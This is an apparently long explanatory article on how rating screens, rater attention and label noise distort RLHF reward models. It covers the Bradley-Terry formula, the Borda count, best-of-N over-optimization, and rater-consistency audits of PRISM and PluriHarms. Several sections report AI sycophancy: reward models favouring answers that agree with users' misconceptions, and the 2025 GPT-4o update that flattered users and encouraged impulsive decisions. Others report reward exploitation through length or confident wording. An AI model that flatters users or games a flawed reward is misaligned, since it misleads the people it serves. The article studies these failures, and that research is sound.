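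Suppose 60% of younger raters and 30% of older raters would choose the longer of two sleep plans after reading both carefully. The screen displays headings in large type, which raises both figures by ten percentage points, so 70% and 40% choose it in the recorded labels. A dataset that keeps every label preserves the true 30-point difference between the groups, but both figures are ten points too high. Separate reward models for younger and older users would both learn this error. Recruiting a third group wouldn't reveal it if its members used the same screen.

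An artifact of data collection can look like diversity of preference. If raters always click on the left-hand response without reading, and the software randomizes which response appears there, each response in a pair will get about half the labels. A strong perspectivist would interpret these labels as showing a population evenly divided on every pair. Real raters are more careful, but any who guess will push the recorded splits toward 50–50.

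Ali and colleagues' participants varied in age, politics and ethnicity, but they all saw the same definitions and knew that their ratings would help train future models. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, people who knew they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often. If that knowledge also made Ali and colleagues' participants stricter about toxicity, it could have affected every group's ratings, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

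The responses raters are shown also limit the preferences they can express. Ali and colleagues cite a finding that 21 leading language models varied much less in their preferences than people in five countries did. If both replies to the business owner are long and polite, a rater who wants a curt answer cannot record that preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish what the labels measure before deciding how to combine them. Developers can vary the collection protocol as well as the raters. For example, if two age groups differ by 30 points in their support for a sleep plan, developers could randomly give half of each group a plain screen without large headings. If support is ten points lower with the plain screen in both groups, leaving the gap at 30, the gap probably comes from the raters and the drop from the screen.

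## What a reward model learns from constructed labels

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the collection protocol. Adding one makes it possible to follow a screen's influence into the scores.

### A protocol term in the formula

Let g stand for the advantage that the collection protocol gives response A over response B, on the same scale as the scores:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + g)))

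Suppose A is a long sleep plan and B is a shorter one that raters like slightly better, so r(A) − r(B) = −0.2. On a neutral screen, A would win 45% of the labels. The actual screen makes length look impressive, which adds 0.6 to the difference. This raises it to −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, and A wins 60% of the labels.

Developers who fit the ordinary formula get a gap of 0.4, so the reward model scores A above B. They can't detect the error from the labels, because a plan that raters really liked better by 0.4 would also have won 60% on a neutral screen.

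Collecting more labels makes the developers more confident in the wrong answer, because it reduces random error without moving A's share from 60% toward the 45% they want to measure. The standard error, which measures how far the share is likely to be off by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) for n independent labels. It falls from 0.049 with 100 labels to 0.0049 with 10,000, at which point the developers can be confident that the share is between 59% and 61%.

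Even this precision can be overstated if raters who work under the same conditions tend to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation between raters in the same group is just 0.1, the labels from all 1,000 are about as precise as those of 48 independent raters.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the standard formula. It assumes that each response has a fixed true value, that each rater misjudges it somewhat, and that the difference between a rater's two misjudgments varies independently around zero. A screen that pushes every rater toward longer responses breaks the last assumption, because the difference then centers on 0.6.

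Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the formula still fits the data perfectly whenever the protocol's effect amounts to a fixed bonus for each response, such as a bonus for length or a familiar format. The fitted score is then the response's value plus its bonus.

### Randomizing the screen

Developers can remove some protocol effects without measuring them. Suppose they show half the raters the screen that favors A by 0.6 and the other half a screen that favors B by 0.6. A wins 60% of labels on the first screen and 31% on the second, for an average of 45%. The fitted gap is now −0.18, close to the true −0.2, and B is correctly ahead.

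Response position is the easiest thing to randomize this way. If raters favor the response on the left, swapping the two responses gives the same advantage to the other one, however large the effect is. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that when the order is random, getting the size of the position effect wrong changes the scores less as the number of comparisons grows.

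Randomizing positions shrinks the differences between scores. If the left-hand position were worth 3 instead of 0.6, A would win 94% of labels on the left and 4% on the right. The average would be 49%, which gives a fitted gap of only −0.04. B would still be ahead, but developers would need far more labels to be sure of it. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a method for correcting position bias in AI judges, calculates that with a position effect of 4, a formula that leaves out position makes the judge look only 8% as sensitive to quality as it really is. A formula that includes position gets the sensitivity right.

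Most parts of a protocol have no such exact opposite. For example, nobody knows which screen would favor short responses exactly as much as large headings favor long ones. If the second screen favored B by only 0.2, A would win 60% of labels on one screen and 40% on the other, and the two plans would tie. Randomization would reduce the error but not remove it, and the result would depend on which screens the developers happened to choose.

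### How training combines different conditions

Labels in one dataset are often collected under different conditions, because instructions change during a project or developers merge two collections. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, including the rater's identity, mood and criterion for judging.

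The usual method of training a reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen at random and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Suppose developers collect preference labels for three responses about sleep: a long plan (A), a short list (B) and a single sentence (C). Raters told to reward thoroughness provide 60% of the labels and rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. Raters told to avoid rewarding padding but still look for practical steps provide the other 40% and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

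| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: short list | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: single sentence | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long plan (A) wins both of its matchups, but the short list (B) has the highest average and therefore the highest score. The fitted scores are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. Under these scores, B would beat A 58% of the time, although raters chose A over B 60% of the time.

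Ranking the short list first may be a sensible compromise, since neither group puts it last. But the ranking depends on choices that have little to do with the quality of A or B. The long plan would have ranked first if the developers had never generated the single sentence, or if more than two-thirds of the labels had come from the instructions about thoroughness.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a few seconds of reading, but a poorer student could miss the chance to go to college as a result.

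The method ranks responses by their average value to users if the hidden conditions add the same kind of random variation to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others judged harm. When the two sets are merged, the raters' instructions become hidden context. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

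| Reward model | Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using a low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row, like those Zhang and colleagues trained, predicts a range of scores. The researchers used a value near the bottom of that range, so a response that is very helpful but also harmful gets a low score. This nearly halved the failures without using information about which instructions each label was based on. The model still failed more than three times as often as the one trained only on harmlessness, though that one was useless for judging helpfulness.

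### Responses that are hard to judge

Average win rates can also put responses in the wrong order when some take more effort to judge than others. Suppose three answers to a tax question are, from best to worst, a correct but technical one (A), a simple one with a subtle mistake (B) and a simple one with obvious mistakes (C). Raters easily see that B is better than C and choose it 70% of the time. They struggle to follow A, so they choose it over each of the others only 52% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but B's average win rate is 59% and A's is 52%, so the reward model ranks the answer with the subtle mistake first.

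Xing gives a similar example and distinguishes two cases that ordinary training can't tell apart. Raters may split about evenly on a pair because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that raters can't easily see. The reward model learns a small gap either way. Xing also shows that the number of labels needed to tell which of two close responses is better rises with the square of the factor by which attention falls. If raters pick up half as much of the difference, developers need about four times as many labels.

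Xing found that votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) contained more circular patterns than chance would produce. In a circular pattern, for example, model X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. No single set of scores can reproduce this. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but people who care about different things would also produce circular patterns.

### Swapping labels at random

Wu followed the choice blindness study with an experiment on how much wrong labels harm reward models. He trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) as reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. He then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

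Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping about 33% halved it for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scored the preferred response higher, hardly changed until the labels were mostly noise.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
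| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks first, so a test that checks only the order won't detect the change.

Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed its original preference on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swap and 23% after the large-margin swap. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Raters are also most likely to construct a preference on the spot for these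 pairs.

Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, and the reward model chose the best of the first N. This procedure, called best-of-N, is a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. He judged the chosen responses with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, because a label that is wrong half the time carries no information. More worryingly, the damaged model's own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer watching them would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

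A reward model trained on pure noise still tended to give longer responses higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.39, where 1 would mean that a longer response always scored higher.

Random swaps only partly model constructed labels. They pull every share toward 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half the labels change, so with enough data the right order can still be recovered. In the worked example, the screen raised A's share from 45% to 60%, which reversed the order. Wu also tested his models on labels without the swaps, whereas developers usually test on labels from the same protocol they trained on. In a test on new labels from the biased screen, a reward model that wrongly prefers A would agree with 60% of them and one that correctly prefers B with only 40%, so the test would pick the wrong model.

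His comparison model also learned from Anthropic's original labels, which reflected that project's instructions and raters. The experiment measures the harm from adding random errors to those labels, but it can't detect bias already in them.

### Confident wording

Some influences on raters come from the response itself. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording makes people overlook mistakes. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Separate groups of people rated the responses for quality, errors and assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of responses for errors.

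Raters missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the response was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Part of that correlation may be justified, since a better answer can warrant a more confident tone, but this doesn't explain why raters missed more errors in assertive responses.

Rushed raters probably rely even more on how a response sounds. Swapping the positions of the responses doesn't correct this, because the confident response sounds the same on either side of the screen and so keeps its bonus, in Xing's terms.

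Hosking and colleagues also looked for this effect in finished models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models did at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many ways besides its preference data.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a false belief. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether preference labels reward it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance that raters preferred a response, holding the others constant.

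Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though it was not always the strongest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels thus contained a modest bias toward the user's beliefs alongside a preference for truthful answers.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a related weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for truthful responses and for a persuasive response that agreed with the user. To make the test hard, they used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually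 scored above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

A larger analysis found that raters' preference for agreement varies by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much each response agreed with the user's claims. They also separated valid claims from invalid ones, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The table shows how often raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

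| User's claim | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The three protocols differed in who judged the responses and how. Anthropic's raters judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users of the site. Raters for Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, were told to follow their own opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who judges, what they see and what kind of judgment they are asked to make. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so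 comparing them can't show how much of the variation comes from the protocol. The comparison is still evidence against the simple explanation that people everywhere reward flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, expect more sycophancy when people label answers to their own prompts, but they haven't tested this. They reason that someone who writes a prompt may prefer the response that matches her own mistake, while a different labeler is less likely to share that mistake.

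### How training magnifies a small bias

A modest bias in the labels can become a large one in a model's behavior. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, reinforcement learning changes how often the language model writes A compared with B as follows:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(gap in scores / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes the two sleep plans equally often and λ is 0.1. The screen's bias gave A a lead of 0.4, so the odds of A over B become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time when it writes one of the two. With labels from a neutral screen, it would have written A 12% of the time. A smaller λ makes the effect stronger. Real training approximates this formula.

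A small bias in the labels can have a much larger effect on what the model writes. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, stressed raters raise a validating response's share from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to its score. At the same λ, the model would then write that response 77% of the time instead of 50%.

Over-optimization is the point at which raising a reward model's score makes the responses worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen with a reward model that is mostly right. A language model writes three responses, and the reward for each is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

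| Response | How often the model writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks useful in an ordinary test. Its one serious mistake is about response 3, which appears in only 2% of attempts. With best-of-N, the chance that response 3 appears at least once rises to 1 − 0.98^N.

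| Attempts (N) | Chance of picking response 3 | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Choosing from four attempts improves quality, mostly by removing response 2. Choosing from 64 makes quality worse than no selection at all, even though the reward never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found the same rise and fall in experiments where a fixed reward model replaced human raters, so that "true" quality could be measured exactly by that model's standards. Constructed labels are one cause of over-optimization, and too little training data is another. But more labels of the same kind won't remove a consistent bonus for length or confidence, which training can exploit.

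Shapira and colleagues work out when this process increases sycophancy. Under light training, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones. They trace this gap to the labels by averaging ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. A strong preference for correction on a few pairs can outweigh a weak preference for agreement on the rest. If raters favor agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and training favors correction.

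They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

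Training on these scores would therefore reduce sycophancy for most prompts in the test. Sharma and colleagues' results were also mixed, since choosing responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during the model's reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labels used to train the public reward models, so their experiment is better evidence of how scores affect behavior than of how raters affect scores.

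### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release the update with this problem.

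The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of a user, may have contributed. This was the company's early assessment, and it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

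The feedback buttons are a collection protocol too. They record the immediate reaction of the person who wrote the prompt, before she knows whether the advice was any good. A user who says she is quitting her job may click thumbs-up on "That's so brave" and regret it a month later. The click accurately records that she liked the reply, but it shouldn't be treated as a record that the reply was good for her. OpenAI said in its initial notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

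OpenAI's checks failed in the way the worked example predicts. Before the release, the company let a small number of users try the model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used it. These users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it had learned to please people in the way the test measured. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data.

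### What a richer model would need

Statisticians can reply that this calls for a better formula. If the protocol affects labels, developers can include g in the model and estimate it along with the scores. In the example with two mirror-image screens, A won 60% of labels on one and 31% on the other, which correspond to log-odds of 0.4 and −0.8. Their average is −0.2, the true gap, and half their difference is 0.6, the effect of the screen. A formula with a screen term recovers both numbers exactly and avoids the slight shrinkage that comes from pooling the labels.

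This works only if the developers recorded which screen produced each label and assigned the screens independently of the responses. If all the long plans appeared on one screen and all the short ones on the other, no formula could separate the effect of the screen from the effect of the plans. The developers must also know that the screens are mirror images. Otherwise, they could tell from 0.4 and −0.8 that the screens differ by 1.2, but not which one, if either, is neutral. They would then have to decide which conditions to treat as the standard.

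A bonus for a feature of the response itself, such as its length, is harder to remove than a bonus for its position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds terms for both to the Bradley-Terry formula. The position effect can be estimated from the data because the same two responses appear in both orders. But a response has the same length in every comparison, so the data can't show how much of a long response's success comes from its length and how much from its quality. Xing proves more generally that labels alone aren't enough to separate how good a response is from how closely raters looked at it and what they favor by default.

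Separating them takes information from outside the labels. To isolate the effect of confident wording, developers could collect preferences between two versions of an answer that make the same claims in different tones. For factual errors, they could have experts check a sample, as Hosking and colleagues did. Response times may help too. In data on a simple visual task, Xing found that response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

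Adding terms to correct for bias can also make a formula less accurate when the judge has no bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested formulas with and without the extra terms on a simulated unbiased judge. The ordinary formula found 86% of the best responses, and the one with extra terms found 79%, because it used some of the data to estimate effects that didn't exist.

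## Testing whether labels record a stable preference

Developers can test whether a label records a stable preference by asking the same rater to judge the pair again. If the preference is stable, the rater should usually make the same choice a week later, even if the question is worded slightly differently or the responses appear in the opposite order. Few preference datasets allow this check, because raters normally judge each pair only once.

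### The audit, step by step

Ghafouri and colleagues give detailed guidelines for such an audit in an appendix to *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the paper in which they identify the three assumptions behind RLHF.

The audit starts by showing raters some items a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. A rater who guesses between two responses will match her earlier choice about half the time.

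A rater may change her answer because she has become better at the task, so the change doesn't prove that she was guessing. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts and later labeled them again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different people.

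Developers can look for shifting standards by having people label the same items again and checking whether the changes mostly go in one direction. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled a rhetorical pattern in research papers, and each saw 80 items a second time without being told. One gave the same label again on 61 items and the other on 67. One of the two changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks more like wavering than a new standard.

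Changes in labels can also follow a pattern that you would miss by only counting them. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The changes weren't random, because the two readings used nearly the same sequence of labels, offset by one step.

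Next, developers reword the question without changing what it asks. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "accurate" can't become "accurate and complete", because that adds a second criterion. Giving each version to half the raters requires no extra labels and shows whether the wording changes the average answer. Giving both versions to the same raters, several days apart, shows which raters change their answers. Rewording can't detect an influence that affects answers to both versions, such as rushing, and someone has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing.

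Developers then swap the positions of the two responses. The table shows how often four imaginary raters would repeat their choice of response.

| Rater | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the order of the two responses exposes a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who always picks the longer response. Developers can save money by repeating a comparison both after a delay and in reversed order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when people rated how similar two responses were. But if a rater changes her answer, developers can't tell whether the delay or the order was responsible, so they should keep some repeats in the original order.

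Developers can also test for a stable preference without repeating items, by comparing a rater's answers to related ones. If she prefers the blunt reply when the user owns a failing business, they can check whether she also prefers it when the user has written a bad poem. A rater with no general view about bluntness may answer such questions inconsistently, even if she gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. But a rater may also have a good reason to treat the two cases differently, such as thinking that an owner facing bankruptcy needs the truth more than an amateur poet does.

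The audit ends with interviews of 10 to 20 raters and a statistical comparison of how different groups answer, because the earlier tests can't reveal that a rater reads "helpful" differently than the company intended. The comparison needs enough raters in each group, and it can't detect a misreading that all the groups share.

### An audit of 400 pairs

Suppose a company shows raters 400 pairs again after a week, and they make the same choice on 320 of them, or 80%. The standard error is

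√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 76% and 84%.

Suppose two raters disagree on 27% of pairs, about the rate for InstructGPT, and one rater asked twice about the same pairs disagrees with herself on 20%. A developer who attributed all 27 points to differences in values would be badly mistaken, because asking a single rater twice already produces 20 points of disagreement.

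The other 7 points are still evidence that raters differ from one another. If a rater's two choices are independent, apart from her own fixed chance of picking each response, the gap is twice the variance of that chance across raters:

0.27 − 0.20 = 2 × variance

The variance is 0.035, so on a typical pair, raters' chances of picking response A have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the gap would be 3 points if true self-agreement were 76% and 11 points if it were 84%.

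Different rating behavior can produce 80% self-agreement, so that figure also doesn't mean that 20% of the labels are wrong. Raters who have firm preferences on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest will repeat their choice 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and 40% of their labels will be guesses. Raters who choose the response they prefer 89% of the time on every pair will also repeat about 80% of their choices. To distinguish these cases, the company could repeat some pairs several times or compare self-agreement on pairs that raters found easy and pairs they found hard.

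Estimates from the 400 repeats become less precise when the company splits them into groups. If raters repeat 84% of their choices on 200 pairs in the original order and 76% on another 200 in reversed order, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 4 points. A gap that size is only just enough to suggest that position matters.

Judging individual raters is even harder. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats, the standard error for a rater whose true rate is 80% is 9 points. About one in 11 such raters would score 65% or less by chance, so a company that fired everyone below 70% would lose some of its reliable raters.

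Real audits of preference labels are rare and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 10 people judged 75 pairs twice and chose the same response 68% of the time overall. The standard error is about 5 points, so the rate is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues use such tests to sort answers into four categories, drawing on the psychology of non-attitudes and constructed preferences.

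| Category | What it is | Typical sign | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no view | It changes on repetition, with no plausible reason to prefer either answer | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed while answering | It changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
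| Measurement artifact | A product of confusion or a faulty question | It makes no sense, or groups understand the question differently | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | It stays the same over time and across wordings | Train on it |

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies, but their signs overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical records. A preference formed while answering can also be stable if the same considerations come to mind every time.

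### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable scores in two public datasets. For PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored answers from 21 language models. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

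Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a conflict when the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the same person gave different scores to an identical response from the same model to an identical prompt. The researchers read these cases and sorted them into categories.

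| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

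PluriHarms contains no identical repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. Both prompts in one of these three pairs asked for ways to tamper with a nuclear reactor's boron controls and defeat its safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, a person's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

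In the other four pairs, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of cases, people scored that prompt more than 15 points lower instead. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, but 6 to a more graphic version.

### What the conflicts establish

The examples show that the same person can score the same thing very differently, but the study doesn't establish how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how often non-attitudes occur among consistent answers. The 57% is therefore a share of the selected conflicts, not of all preference labels.

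The researchers also decided which cases were non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They treated this pattern as evidence for their categories, but it follows largely from how they sorted the cases. Someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 may have no view about greetings, or may have used the slider carelessly.

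Of the 136 PRISM conflicts, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the person may have had a good reason to change the score.

Even the identical cases may not be repeated judgments made at different times. PRISM participants opened each conversation by scoring responses from up to four models, then continued with their favorite, which supplied two responses at each later turn. A model can produce the same short reply twice, and the filters that Ghafouri and colleagues list don't exclude two copies on one screen. Different scores for those copies would be odd, but they wouldn't show that a preference had changed over time.

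An appendix gives a much higher rate of conflict for PRISM, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%), at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain why there are so many more pairs. The larger set may include pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt, since PRISM's roughly 8,000 opening prompts, with up to four answers each, would give up to 48,000 such pairs. People should often score different answers differently. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, which appears to come from this larger set.

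The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% includes differences that the researchers expected. Under the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 conflicts were cases where someone rated the worse prompt as more harmful. The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions would produce more than 240 conflicts. Counting only large differences on equivalent prompts and differences in the wrong direction leaves 78 cases, or 11.6%.

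The two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent either. They averaged 79.6 and 64.7 among the 91 people who rated both, while the averages in each of the other two equivalent pairs were within about a point of each other. In the higher-scoring prompt, the user asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, which may sound more like sabotage than the other prompt's request to maximize power output. The gap could reflect a shared reaction to wording or a sensible judgment about what the user intends. Neither would justify one person's scores of 100 and 0, but the gap in averages isn't clear evidence of unstable preferences.

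### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters were more lenient. For each rater, they measured how much harm scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A result near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random.

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by roughly 6.6 points.

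This measure of consistency compares a rater's scores across different prompts within a theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Suppose one rater gives five dangerous prompts 100 each, and another gives them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The first counts as perfectly consistent, although the second may have noticed real differences between the prompts. Raters who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. Dividing by each rater's usual variation corrects for raters who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for those who reach the top of the scale only on dangerous themes.

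The appendix also doesn't show how the researchers calculated that filtering changes the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. The majority's verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Dropping half the raters at random would presumably also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

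Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. A company that filtered this way could make its model more cautious and mistake the change for an improvement in data quality.

### Evidence that labels carry stable information

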